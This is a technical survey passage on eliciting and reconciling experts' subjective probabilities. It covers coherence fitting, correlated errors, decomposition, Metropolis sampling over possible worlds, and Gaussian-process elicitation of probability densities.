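The arithmetic is harder for conditional probabilities because some laws of probability involve sums and others involve products. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums but makes the original sums nonlinear. Lindley and colleagues therefore start from a rough guess, replace the nonlinear constraints with linear approximations near it, solve the easier problem, and repeat if necessary.

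Other measures of distance can replace squared distance, and each implies something about the errors. Hess and Levine compare two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When several estimates concern the same event, one version averages their log-odds and the other averages the probabilities. For estimates of 0.5 and 0.99, the results are 0.91 and 0.745. Hess and Levine prove that the version that averages probabilities gives the most likely beliefs if each estimate is the proportion of successes in a separate sample of trials. Sundh and colleagues think people make such judgements in a similar way, by recalling a handful of cases. An analyst who accepts their account has a reason to average the probabilities, at least when one answer is extreme.

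Another argument for least squares doesn't require an underlying belief. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the theorem mentioned earlier, that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent one scores better whatever happens. For the Brier score, the nearest coherent forecast by squared distance always does. Suppose a fan gives a team a 0.95 chance of winning a cup final but only a 0.55 chance of reaching it. The nearest coherent answer is 0.75 for both. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.205 to 0.125 if the team wins the cup, from 1.105 to 0.625 if it loses the final, and from 1.205 to 1.125 if it doesn't reach the final.

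This guarantee covers scores, not how well the forecast estimates the fan's beliefs. The fan may have mixed up the questions, in which case 0.75 is a poor estimate of either belief. Many other coherent forecasts might score even better.

In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of them gave coherent answers, and the nearest coherent probabilities were reliably more accurate on a quadratic score. If "nearest" means the smallest squared distance, the theorem guarantees that the total score would improve. The size of the improvement is therefore informative, but the fact that the score improved is not evidence about whether the students had coherent beliefs.

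Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues note in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* that least squares can be seen as a special case of the 1979 model, with independent and equally large errors. The two justifications lead to the same numbers, but only the measurement model also gives a precision for each number. That precision is only as reliable as the assumption that the errors are independent.

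### Asking about a crisis in two ways

Lindley and colleagues also propose asking the expert extra questions to improve the estimate for a single event, which they call extending the conversation. Their example is the probability of a major American energy crisis in the next decade.

The expert's direct answer is 0.7. The expert then considers whether someone will develop effective new ways to use solar energy, and puts the probability of a crisis at 0.5 if so and 0.8 if not. Suppose for now that the probability of solar success is known to be 0.5. The indirect answer is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65.

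If each of the expert's three answers has an independent error with variance σ², the direct answer has variance σ². In the indirect answer, each error counts only half, so the variance is (0.25 + 0.25)σ² = 0.5σ². The indirect answer is thus twice as precise and gets twice the weight:

(0.7 + 2 × 0.65)/3 = 0.67.

The precisions of the two routes add, so the reconciled answer is three times as precise as the direct one. Measuring the errors in log-odds also gives 0.67, with slightly more than three times the precision of the direct answer.

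In practice the expert has to estimate the probability of solar success too. If that estimate is as noisy as the others, precision increases by a factor of 2.70 instead of 3, and the reconciled answer remains 0.67. The loss grows with the gap between the conditional probabilities. If they were 0.1 and 0.9, precision would increase by a factor of only 1.88, because an error in the probability of solar success would shift the indirect answer more.

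The same method applies to the earlier oil embargo example, in which the direct answer was 0.6 and the indirect answer was 0.50. If all the errors are independent and equal in size, including the error in the 0.2 probability of an embargo, the reconciled answer is 0.55 and its precision is about twice that of the direct answer.

### When the errors are shared

A tripling of precision from two extra questions seems implausibly large, and adding more questions makes the gain even less plausible. If the expert considers n equally likely scenarios with known probabilities, the precision rises to n + 1 times its original value. Ten scenarios would make the answer 11 times as precise, though the expert knows no more than before.

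The calculation wrongly treats the errors as independent. An expert who has just read an alarming article about oil is likely to overstate the chance of a crisis in the direct answer and in both conditional answers, with and without new solar methods. Lindley and colleagues expect errors to be positively correlated in this way in most applications.

To see their effect, divide each error into a part that all the answers share and a part that is unique to each answer. Let r be the correlation between any two errors, so that the shared part has variance rσ² and the unique part has variance (1 − r)σ². Reconciling the three answers of the energy example averages out the unique parts but leaves the shared part untouched. The variance of the result is

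rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/3.

With r = 0.5, this is 0.67σ², so the precision rises by 50 percent instead of tripling. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation between errors | Precision, compared with the direct answer | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 times | 42% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 32% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 18% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 7% |

Adding scenarios does not solve the problem either. With a correlation of 0.5, the precision never exceeds twice its original value, however many scenarios the expert considers.

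The reconciled probability is 0.67 at every correlation in the table. Lindley and colleagues conclude that correlations generally have little effect on the reconciled probabilities but a large effect on their precision. The example makes the probability look especially stable because any compromise between 0.65 and 0.70 is close to 0.67. Precision matters for a second-order distribution, since an analyst who ignores shared errors may estimate the belief well and still be far too certain of the estimate.

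Correlations are hard to measure, and the value of 0.5 is an illustration, not an estimate from data. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking the expert for a range around one answer, and then for a new range assuming that another answer is fixed. If the errors are normal, a correlation of 0.5 shrinks the range by only 13 percent, for example from 0.20 to 0.17. Few people could report such a small difference reliably. Lindley and colleagues also think the task may be too demanding, and propose asking for upper and lower limits on the correlation instead. The analyst can then report a range of precisions.

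### Should experts break a question into parts?

The energy example seems to support the common advice to break a hard question into easier ones, but whether this reduces noise depends on how the parts are combined. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general formula for the random error of a combined answer in terms of the properties of its parts.

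Averaging over scenarios reduces noise because each error gets a weight below 1. Adding up separate causes does not have this advantage. If an expert adds the probabilities of four ways a dam could fail, and each probability has an independent error with variance σ², the total has error variance 4σ², so a direct answer with error variance σ² would be better.

Multiplying the steps in a chain can look far more precise than it is. Suppose an accident requires three failures in a row, each with a probability of 0.3, so the product is 0.027. If every answer, including a direct one, has an error of the same size in probability, reconciling the product with a direct answer gives an estimate 42 times as precise as the direct answer alone. But equal errors in probability would mean that an error of 0.1 is as likely in a direct answer near 0.027 as in an answer of 0.3. If the errors are instead equal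 in log-odds, the reconciled estimate is only about 1.6 times as precise as the direct answer.

Lindley and colleagues report a similarly large gain in precision for an election with two races. An observer gives a probability of 0.1 to Democrats winning both, and reconciling this with the observer's other answers yields 0.129 with 7.9 times the precision. This gain also depends on assuming that the errors are independent and equal in size on the probability scale. Both assumptions are doubtful when one observer answers several questions about the same election.

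Experiments support some kinds of decomposition. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or through conditional probabilities for a related event. The indirect answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The measurement model predicts this, but the paper also offers a second explanation, that the indirect method made the answers less extreme. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from correcting a bias. General knowledge also differs from forecasting, where the shared errors may be larger.

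Decomposition can also make estimates worse. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people questions about quantities, some by direct estimate and others by estimating components to multiply. The typical direct estimate of the number of car accidents per year in the United States was wrong by a factor of 93, and decomposition reduced this to 1.9. For annual Argentine immigration to the United States, decomposition increased the typical error from a factor of 4.9 to 47. It improved estimates for five of the six questions with very large answers, but worsened them for three of the four with small ones.

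MacGregor and Armstrong think decomposition should help when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and their errors don't have a strong positive correlation. The immigration question didn't meet the first condition, because people disagreed about each component as much as they did about the total. Multiplication compounds shared errors, so if two components are each 20 percent too high, their product is 44 percent too high. Only small probabilities can be wrong by such large factors, but the same conditions should apply to probabilities in general.

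The model implies that the direct answer is worth keeping along with the parts. In the energy example, discarding it would lose a third of the available precision if the errors were independent. Combining estimates is most useful when they draw on different information. Brown and Lindley describe an American defence official who had to estimate the number of Soviet soldiers in Eastern Europe. The official could multiply an earlier count by the growth since then, or take a reliable figure for one part of Poland and divide it by that area's share of the total. The two methods gave quite different answers, but they relied on different evidence. Combining them would add more than asking about five scenarios with the same evidence in mind.

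Independent routes to a probability can still give a misleading estimate if the questions introduce a bias. *Support Theory* (1994) reports experiments in which people gave an event a higher probability after its description listed the ways it could happen. Suppose an engineer gives a dam a 0.30 chance of failing, but gives probabilities of 0.15, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10 to failure from four mutually exclusive causes that cover every possibility. These four probabilities add up to 0.45. A least-squares fit that assumes errors of equal size in probability lowers each of the four by 0.03 and raises the total to 0.33. Assuming errors of equal size in log-odds instead gives a total of about 0.38.

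Neither calculation accounts for why the numbers disagree. Listing the causes may have inflated the engineer's answers, in which case the total should have stayed near 0.30. Alternatively, the direct question may have led the engineer to overlook some causes, and 0.45 would then be closer to what the engineer believes after thinking about them.

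## How is a second-order distribution computed for many linked events?

A least-squares fit gives one best set of coherent beliefs. Paaß instead computes a probability distribution over all the coherent sets an expert might hold, for any number of events and any links between them.

### Possible worlds

The weather forecaster from earlier gave 0.4 for rain on day one, 0.8 for rain on day two if day one is wet, and 0.2 for rain on both days. The two days can turn out in four ways: wet then wet, wet then dry, dry then wet, or dry then dry. Paaß calls each such complete description a possible world. A coherent set of beliefs about the two days is a list of four probabilities, one for each world, that add up to 1.

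The list determines every other probability. The chance of a wet first day is the sum of the first two entries, and the chance of a wet second day after a wet first day is the first entry divided by that sum. Each of the forecaster's three answers is therefore a noisy measurement of a probability the analyst could calculate from the list.

An expert can give a probability, a ratio, a comparison ("A is more likely than B"), or a yes or no answer to a question such as "Is the probability at least 0.8?" For that question, the measurement distribution needs only two numbers: how often the expert would say yes if their belief is at least 0.8, and how often they would say yes if it isn't.

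### An error as a number of cases

Paaß mostly uses a binomial measurement distribution for stated probabilities. The analyst treats an expert who says 0.7 as someone who has seen n cases and observed the event in 70 percent of them. If the event's true probability is p, the proportion observed in n cases has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the analyst can convert any assumed error into a value of n.

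Suppose the analyst thinks the expert's 0.7 is accurate to within 0.1 in 90 percent of cases. In a normal distribution, 90 percent of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation is 0.1/1.645 = 0.0608, and

n = 0.7 × 0.3/0.0608² = 57.

If the answer is accurate only to within 0.2, n falls to 14, because doubling the error divides the number of cases by four.

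With a flat prior, the second-order distribution for a single statement is a beta distribution, a curve defined between 0 and 1. For 57 cases, the curve is narrow and nearly symmetrical, with a peak at 0.7 and 90 percent of its area between 0.59 and 0.79. For 14 cases, it also peaks at 0.7 but is broader, with a longer tail on the low side and 90 percent of its area between 0.48 and 0.85.

The binomial model can also handle a stated probability of 0, which has no finite log-odds. If the analyst treats that 0 as no occurrences in 57 cases, the underlying belief still has a 5 percent chance of being above 0.05.

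Paaß uses errors of 0.1 and 0.2 in this 90 percent sense, so the standard deviations for a stated 0.7 are only 0.06 and 0.12. The students' noise was larger, at 0.17 to 0.26 near the middle of the scale, which makes an answer equivalent to only 4 to 9 cases. Assuming 57 cases is therefore generous for anyone whose noise the analyst hasn't measured.

How many cases an expert's range is worth depends heavily on what the range is taken to mean. Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull (2013), in *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, asked three paediatric cardiologists how often newborns with each of 27 heart diseases would show particular signs. The doctors agreed on nearly 1,000 ranges. For example, they expected 30 to 40 percent of babies with an underdeveloped left side of the heart to make grunting sounds. Spiegelhalter and colleagues treated this range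 as one standard deviation either side of 0.35, making it worth 0.35 × 0.65/0.05² = 91 cases. But nobody had told the doctors what a range should mean. If they meant a 90 percent range, their answer was worth 246 cases.

These imaginary cases describe the doctors' uncertainty about a frequency, not an analyst's uncertainty about the doctors' beliefs, but the arithmetic is the same. They also make the probability easy to update, because real cases can simply be added to them. Of 19 babies with the condition, 7 grunted, so the 32 imaginary cases of grunting out of 91 became 39 out of 110, and the probability rose only from 0.352 to 0.355.

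The doctors' probabilities matched the records of 200 babies well, except at the ends of the scale. They gave 3,210 events a probability of 0, and 74 of those events happened. Some of these may reflect mistakes in the reports, which came in by telephone from other hospitals. Still, the formula treats a range of "0 to 0 percent" as an infinite number of cases because the range has no width. If the doctors are equally certain about every other answer to the question, no amount of evidence can change the 0. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggest treating such answers as 0 to 4 percent.

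### Combining the statements

Each statement contributes a likelihood. If an expert states s for some quantity, the statement is worth n cases and the true value is q, the likelihood is proportional to

q^(ns) × (1 − q)^(n(1 − s)).

Paaß multiplies the likelihoods of all the statements and then applies Bayes' theorem, as before, to get the second-order distribution over lists of probabilities.

Suppose each of the weather forecaster's answers is worth 20 cases. Let a be the probability of rain on day one and c the probability of rain on day two after a wet day one, so that rain on both days has probability ac. The combined likelihood is

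a⁸(1 − a)¹² × c¹⁶(1 − c)⁴ × (ac)⁴(1 − ac)¹⁶.

It is largest when a is 0.34 and c is 0.78, which makes the chance of rain on both days 0.27. All three values differ from the forecaster's answers of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. With a flat prior, these values also minimise the version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Hess and Levine connect with sampling, with each answer weighted by its number of cases.

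Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the errors are independent. Paaß acknowledges that statements based on common information may have correlated errors, but uses the product because it is much simpler. As in the energy example, this can exaggerate the precision. If five experts who have read the same report each say 0.7, give or take 0.1, multiplying their likelihoods counts their answers as 5 × 57 = 285 cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the five answers are equivalent to only 95 cases.

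### Why the exact calculation is infeasible

The weather problem has four possible worlds, but the number doubles with every event added. Ten events have 1,024 possible worlds and forty have about 1.1 trillion. To find the probability that a belief about forty events lies between, say, 0.6 and 0.7, the analyst would have to add up the second-order distribution over every list of 1.1 trillion probabilities that puts the belief in that range.

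One way around this is to assume that most events don't affect each other directly. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes a diagnostic network for newborns with 20 variables and more than a billion possible combinations of values. A clinician drew arrows only where one variable directly influences another, which reduced the problem to 230 separate numbers. But because these numbers can vary freely, almost any answers the expert gives will be coherent. An analyst who asks only for these numbers will find no contradictions from which to estimate the noise.

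Predd and colleagues note that even finding the single nearest coherent set is NP-hard when the events can have any logical structure, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their algorithm is fast because it enforces coherence only within small, overlapping groups of forecasts, but it may leave contradictions between the groups.

Paaß replaces the list of probabilities with a sample of possible worlds. In a sample of 200 worlds, an event that holds in 140 of them has a probability of 0.7. For forty events, such a sample is a table of 8,000 yes-or-no entries instead of a trillion probabilities. The sample omits most possible worlds, but this matters little for questions about one or two events.

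A sample of 200 worlds is too small for questions about rare conditions. If a disease has a probability of 0.01, it appears in only about two of the worlds, and the chance of a symptom given the disease can then only be 0, 0.5 or 1. To solve this, Paaß includes the disease in half of the worlds and gives those worlds very little weight.

### The Metropolis algorithm

One sample represents one coherent set of beliefs. To get a distribution, Paaß uses the Metropolis algorithm, a method from statistical physics that changes the sample over and over in small random steps. Each step has three parts:

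- The algorithm proposes a small change, such as switching day one from wet to dry in a few worlds.
- It calculates the likelihood of the expert's statements under the new sample and divides it by their likelihood under the old one.
- If this ratio is 1 or more, it accepts the change. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio, and keeps the old sample if it rejects.

The probability of acceptance is therefore

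min(1, new likelihood/old likelihood).

In the weather problem, a sample of 100 worlds might contain 32 that are wet on both days, 8 wet then dry, 20 dry then wet, and 40 dry on both days. The chance of rain is then 0.40 on day one and 0.32 on both days together. Suppose the algorithm proposes making day one dry in four of the 32 worlds and one of the 8. The chance of rain on day one falls to 0.35 and the chance of rain on both days falls to 0.28, while the probability of rain on day two given rain on day one stays at 0.8. The forecaster's three answers are 1.31 times as likely under the new sample, so the algorithm accepts the change. If it later proposes the reverse change, it accepts with probability 1/1.31 = 0.76.

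Because the algorithm sometimes accepts changes that make the set of beliefs less probable, it keeps moving among all the plausible sets instead of stopping at the most probable one, and it spends more time on the more probable sets. After enough steps, the share of time it has spent on samples where rain on both days has a probability above 0.3 approximates the second-order probability of that range. The algorithm never has to compute the total over all possible lists, because any constant multiplying both likelihoods cancels in their ratio.

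The early steps still depend on the arbitrary starting sample, and strongly conflicting statements can trap the algorithm far from the best region. Paaß shortens this phase with simulated annealing, which raises the likelihood to a power β that starts near 0 and grows to 1. When β is 0.1, a statement worth 57 cases counts as 5.7, so the algorithm can move freely at first. Letting β grow far beyond 1 would force the algorithm towards the peak and give a single best answer instead of a distribution.

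### A test with four events

Paaß tried the algorithm on a network in which two symptoms, A and B, affect the chances of two outcomes, C and D. He assumed that several experts had given probabilities that were accurate to within 0.1 or 0.2 in 90 percent of cases. He ran the algorithm with a sample of 200 worlds, then added a statement from another expert that A has a probability of 0.7 if B is present, accurate to within 0.1. The table gives the median of the second-order distribution for three probabilities, with the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile in brackets.

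| Probability of D | Without the extra statement | With the extra statement |
|---|---|---|
| If B is present | 0.781 (0.589 to 0.906) | 0.765 (0.550 to 0.845) |
| If B is absent | 0.486 (0.259 to 0.629) | 0.330 (0.183 to 0.498) |
| If A and B are both absent | 0.347 (0.098 to 0.593) | 0.120 (0.019 to 0.339) |

Most of these ranges are more than 0.3 wide, so reporting only the medians would suggest much more precision than the experts provided. Knowing more about a patient can even widen the range. Before the extra statement, the range for D was wider when the analyst knew that both symptoms were absent than when the analyst knew only that B was absent.

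The extra statement concerns patients with B, but oddly, it barely changes the estimate for them and greatly changes the estimate for patients without B. Adding up Paaß's medians for the sixteen worlds gives a rough check. The probability of A rises from about 0.77 to 0.81 when B is present, moving away from the new expert's 0.7, and falls from about 0.67 to 0.31 when B is absent.

We would expect those changes if the expert had instead given a 0.7 chance that A is absent when B is absent. D would then become less likely without B, because a patient without B would probably also lack A. The description of the statement may contain a misprint, or the simulation may not have settled. Either way, the test shows that a statement about one pair of events can change conclusions about another pair, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm gives the right numbers.

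Paaß then added a statement that B has a probability of 0.3 if A is absent, which partly contradicted the others. To find the source of the conflict, Paaß compared each statement with the final estimate of the same quantity, and the 0.7 fit worst.

The statement with the worst fit isn't necessarily the mistaken one. Suppose two experts give the same event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the analyst assigns these answers standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. The compromise is about 0.56, which is 0.6 standard deviations from the more trusted answer and 1.2 from the other. The 0.8 has the worse fit only because the analyst trusted it less.

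The largest test had 40 events and more than 400 randomly generated statements, each relating up to four events. The algorithm settled after two minutes on an IBM mainframe of the time. This is good evidence of speed but little evidence of accuracy, because Paaß doesn't compare the results with a known answer.

### Evidence that doesn't single out a world

Some evidence supports a group of possibilities without favouring any one of them. Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, represents such evidence by assigning "mass" to the group as a whole. In Paaß's example with three possible worlds, world 1 gets a mass of 0.3, world 3 gets 0.1, the pair "2 or 3" gets 0.4, and "1, 2 or 3" gets the remaining 0.2, which represents ignorance about which world is the true one.

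Paaß treats these masses as the output of an imprecise measuring device. When the truth is world 1, the device sometimes reports "1" and sometimes only "1, 2 or 3". When the truth is world 3, it may report "3", "2 or 3", or "1, 2 or 3". The analyst doesn't know how often the device gives the vaguer reports. The measurement distribution therefore assigns the same likelihood to every list of probabilities that could have produced the masses, and zero to the rest.

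World 1 must have a probability of at least 0.3, since only world 1 can produce the report "1". It can't exceed 0.5, because worlds 2 and 3 must account for the other 0.1 and 0.4. Dempster–Shafer theory gives the same limits. With a flat prior, Paaß's method also gives a distribution between them, with an average of 0.39. But the masses alone give no reason to prefer 0.39 to 0.31 or 0.49, so the shape of the distribution comes entirely from the prior.

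### Experts who won't give numbers

A similar approach is possible when experts are reluctant to give exact probabilities. In the 1995 paper *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2013) turn whatever the expert is willing to say into equations and inequalities about the probabilities of the possible worlds. They then draw lists of probabilities at random, with all lists equally likely, and discard those that violate any of the expert's statements. The remaining lists form the second-order distribution.

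Their example concerns HIV infection, needle sharing, sexual intercourse and condom use, which give sixteen possible worlds. The claim that needle sharing makes infection more likely becomes four inequalities, one for each combination of intercourse and condom use. For their calculation, Druzdzel and van der Gaag used four other pieces of information:

- People use condoms only during intercourse.
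- Intercourse is more common than needle sharing.
- Infection is more likely given needle sharing than given intercourse.
- Needle sharing accounts for between 10 and 25 percent of infections.

They collected 10,000 lists that fitted all four. In these lists, the probability of infection for a person who shares needles and has intercourse without a condom ranged from 0 to 1. An interval would therefore have been useless, but the distribution at least shows which values are more common.

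In Paaß's terms, this method uses a measurement distribution without noise, which assumes that the expert never says anything false. If the statements contradict each other, no list is consistent with all of them. Druzdzel and van der Gaag see this as an opportunity to suggest that the expert revise the least reliable statement, which they expect will usually be a number rather than a qualitative claim. That is sensible when the expert is still available. Paaß's method can produce an answer without consulting the expert again, but only because the analyst has decided in advance how much to trust each statement.

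Strict statements also make sampling slow, because most random lists violate at least one of them. Druzdzel and van der Gaag propose first calculating limits on each world's probability, then drawing only within those limits. They also divide large networks into small groups of closely related variables.

### What the prior decides

Treating all lists as equally likely implies strong opinions about individual events before the expert has given any probabilities. With four events, the probability of any one of them is the sum of eight of the sixteen entries in the list. High and low entries tend to cancel out, so about 90 percent of random lists give the event a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. With ten events, about 90 percent give it a probability between 0.47 and 0.53.

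This prior counts as 14 imaginary cases with four events and 1,022 with ten, half of them successes. If an expert says 0.7 and that answer counts as 57 cases, the most likely value moves to 0.66 with four events but only to 0.51 with ten. The prior also distorts the result when experts make strict statements. If an expert says only that one of the ten events has a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, almost all the surviving lists will give it a probability between 0.60 and 0.61. Druzdzel and van der Gaag divide a network into small groups of variables to save time, which also keeps this distortion small.

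The Metropolis algorithm can introduce the same kind of prior by accident. If 90 percent of the worlds in a sample are wet and the algorithm picks one at random to switch, it will probably turn a wet world dry. Without evidence, these switches would keep the share of wet worlds close to a half. Paaß avoids this by first choosing with equal probability whether to raise or lower the share, and then picking the worlds to change. Every probability from 0 to 1 is then equally likely for each event before the evidence arrives.

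But this solution has a hidden drawback, because Paaß changes each event without regard to the others. Before any evidence, the worlds where A holds are a random selection with respect to B, so the two events are almost independent. If the analyst knows only that A and B each have a probability of 0.5, the chance that both happen could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Its 90 percent range is 0.03 to 0.47 if all the lists that fit are equally likely, but only 0.22 to 0.28 under Paaß's scheme with 200 worlds.

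Paaß recommends larger samples for greater accuracy, but under this scheme they also strengthen the presumption of independence. With 2,000 worlds, the range in the example shrinks to between 0.24 and 0.26. An analyst who wants a different prior can multiply each likelihood in the acceptance step by the prior probability of the corresponding list.

Paaß lists the choice of prior as an open problem. The analyst can run the algorithm without any statements and look at the probabilities it produces for the events of interest, including how they depend on each other. Where adding the statements hardly changes the distribution, it reflects the prior rather than the expert's beliefs, so the analyst has to ask the expert about those events directly.

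## How certain can we be of an expert's whole distribution?

So far, the experts have judged events that either happen or don't. But an engineer designing an oil platform needs to know how high the waves could get, and a belief about such a quantity includes infinitely many probabilities, one for each height the waves might exceed. Statisticians represent this belief as a density, a curve whose area between any two values is the probability that the quantity lies between them.

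An expert cannot state infinitely many probabilities, so analysts ask for a few summaries, such as the quartiles, the three values that divide the range of possibilities into four equally probable parts. They usually then choose a standard family of curves and report the curve in it that fits best. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) object that this forces the expert's belief into that family's shape and ignores the many other curves that would fit equally well. They propose a second-order distribution over whole curves instead.

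### A probability distribution over curves

Their method uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves instead of numbers. In the standard definition, also used in Colman's doctoral thesis *Prior distributions for Bayesian inference about extremes* (2024), the heights of the curve at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Heights at neighbouring points are strongly correlated, which makes the curves smooth.

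Before hearing from the expert, the analyst expects the density to look roughly like a bell curve g, with an unknown centre and an unknown variance v. The covariance between the heights of the expert's curve at two points x and y is

σ² × g(x) × g(y) × exp[−(x − y)²/(2vb)].

Here σ controls how far the expert's curve may stray from the bell, in proportion to the bell's height. If σ is 0.25, the curve has a standard deviation of 0.1 where the bell is 0.4 high, and 0.0025 where the bell is 0.01 high. The parameter b controls how smooth the curve is. If b is 1, the curve's heights at two points have a correlation of 0.61 when the points are one standard deviation of the bell apart, and 0.01 when they are three apart.

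The expert's answers are areas under the curve. Areas under a Gaussian process are also normally distributed, so the analyst can update on them with Bayes' theorem. The update raises the curve where the expert gave more probability than the bell curve does and lowers it where the expert gave less. The correlations spread each correction to nearby points. The analyst doesn't know σ, b, or the bell curve's centre and variance, so a sampling algorithm like the one Paaß used draws plausible values for them. The analyst then draws a curve for each set of values and discards any curve that falls below zero.

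The remaining curves are a sample from the second-order distribution. To find out how uncertain the expert's mean is, for example, the analyst calculates the mean of every curve and looks at the spread.

### Three answers, many curves

Suppose an expert gives quartiles of 1, 1.7 and 2.7. The gamma, lognormal and log-logistic distributions, all standard for positive quantities, fit these answers well, but their means are about 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. The means differ mainly because the quartiles put a quarter of the probability above 2.7 but don't specify how it is spread there. Raising the average of that top quarter by 1 raises the overall mean by 0.25.

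An analyst who chose only one of these curves would report its mean as if it were certain. The Gaussian process instead gives a range of plausible means. If the analyst treats all three quartiles as exact, the width of that range reflects only the small number of answers.

Also asking for the 95th percentile would distinguish the two curves if the expert could answer precisely, because the gamma curve puts it at about 4.7 and the lognormal curve at about 5.6. But an expert whose belief follows the lognormal curve gives the quantity a 92 percent chance of being below 4.7. If that expert mistook 92 percent for 95 percent, they would give the gamma curve's answer.

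Starting from a bell curve also affects the result. *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions* (Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley, 2007) replaces the bell curve with a t curve, which has thicker tails. Four units from the centre, a t curve with three degrees of freedom is almost 70 times as high as a bell curve of the same scale. Since the process allows deviations in proportion to the height of the expected curve, the t curve leaves much more room for extreme values. The revised method can also use judgements about where the peak is.

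Colman explains that Gosling and colleagues had noticed another problem with the original method. The method estimates σ from how badly a bell curve fits the expert's answers, so a perfect fit suggests that σ is zero. The analyst may then appear to know the whole curve with no uncertainty, even though three answers can't rule out a different shape between and beyond them.

### When the answers are noisy too

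Oakley and O'Hagan also allow for noise by adding a random error to each stated probability, much as in the 1979 model. Suppose the analyst expects an interval to have a probability of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the expert says 0.40. If the answer is exact, every remaining curve has an area of 0.40 over that interval. If the answer has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the analyst's estimate becomes 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.045.

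Allowing for even a little noise in an expert's answers can change which shapes are possible for the distribution. For example, if the answers rule out every smooth curve with a single peak when taken as exact, a small amount of noise can make such a curve possible.

Colman ran into this problem in January 2024 when asking the offshore engineer Rod Rainey about the "10-year wave" at a site in the Gulf of Alaska, meaning the wave height with a 1 in 10 chance of being exceeded in any year. Rainey said it was between 13 and 19 metres, most likely 16, and equally likely to be below 15, between 15 and 17, or above 17.

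Each of these three ranges is 2 metres wide and has a probability of one third, so the curve has the same average height in all of them. A curve with a single peak at 16 would be higher on average between 15 and 17 than on either side, so only a flat line fits the answers exactly. If Rainey's underlying beliefs for the three ranges were 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, the curve could have a gentle peak, and the errors would be less than 0.03. A triangular curve that falls to zero at 13 and 19 would need larger errors, because its probability below 15 is only 0.22.

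Rainey noticed the contradiction and changed 15 and 17 to 15.5 and 16.5, which are almost exactly the values for the triangular curve. Rainey thought the mistake might have come from being used to quartiles rather than thirds. If so, the mistake was not random, and an analyst who had assumed a little noise would have inferred a flatter curve than Rainey intended.

This was Rainey's second interview. Twenty months earlier, Rainey had given a range of 13 to 25 metres for the same wave, with equal chances of it being below 17, between 17 and 21, and above 21. Rainey's probability of a height above 17 metres therefore fell from two thirds in the first interview to one third at the start of the second. If the whole change was noise, it would suggest an error of about 1.0 in log-odds in each answer, more than the 0.8 suggested earlier for unpractised people. But Colman explained the question more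 fully after Rainey had first answered it, so Rainey may have understood it differently the second time.

The stated limits can be noisy too. Colman combined Rainey's revised answers with wave records from a buoy at the site and got an estimate of 13.4 metres, barely above Rainey's minimum. Replacing the curves that stopped at Rainey's limits with normal curves lowered the estimate to 13.2 metres, with a 95 percent range extending down to 12.7.

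### Chips and bins

An expert can also give a rough curve by distributing gaming chips among bins that each cover a range of values. With 10 chips, every stated probability is rounded to a multiple of 0.1. In *Prior elicitation and evaluation of imprecise judgements for Bayesian analysis*, Daneshkhah, Hosseinian-Far and colleagues add this rounding error to the Gaussian process method. They test it on a simulated expert whose belief about how often a piece of equipment works when needed follows a known beta curve.

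| Chips | Analyst's 95 percent interval for the expert's mean | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.694 to 0.734 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.684 to 0.706 | 0.023 |
| 40 | 0.705 to 0.717 | 0.013 |

Daneshkhah and colleagues point out that the analyst's uncertainty falls as the number of chips rises, but the analyst is becoming more certain of a wrong answer. The beta curve they assume has parameters 4 and 2, so its mean is 4/6 = 0.667, which is outside all three intervals.

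Rounding can't be the main reason, since the probabilities stated with 20 chips are all within about 0.013 of the true ones. The method starts from a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so it may give some weight to success rates above 1. The width of the interval is a poor guide to its accuracy if the model has the wrong shape.

Having the expert draw the whole curve would provide many more summaries. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) cites an experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild in which online workers built a distribution with a graphical tool, and reports that statistics calculated from the distributions were more accurate than the workers' direct answers.

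But a drawing still leaves some doubt about the belief, because the expert might just as readily have drawn a slightly different curve. If the drawing is too high at one point, it is probably too high at neighbouring points too. Daneshkhah and colleagues therefore also propose a model in which the error is a smooth random curve. In this model, the analyst remains uncertain however many points the expert provides, for the same reason that extra scenarios couldn't eliminate the shared error in the energy example.

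### Questions that are easier to answer

Analysts can also reduce noise by choosing better questions. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, asked 82 students in Rotterdam about the temperature there and in New York on a day in January. In one type of question, students chose between a bet that paid €50 if the temperature was below a given value and one that paid €50 if it was above. The value at which a student switches bets is the median of that student's belief distribution. Attitudes to risk shouldn't affect this value, because both bets offer the same prize.

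Other questions compared a bet with a guaranteed payment, so the answers also depended on how much the student disliked risk. The typical error was about three times as large for these questions, although some of it may come from flaws in the formulas for attitudes to risk. The students answered some questions twice in the same session, and the correlations between their two answers were all above 0.67. By the formula used earlier for reliability, noise accounted for at most about a third of the variation between students' answers.

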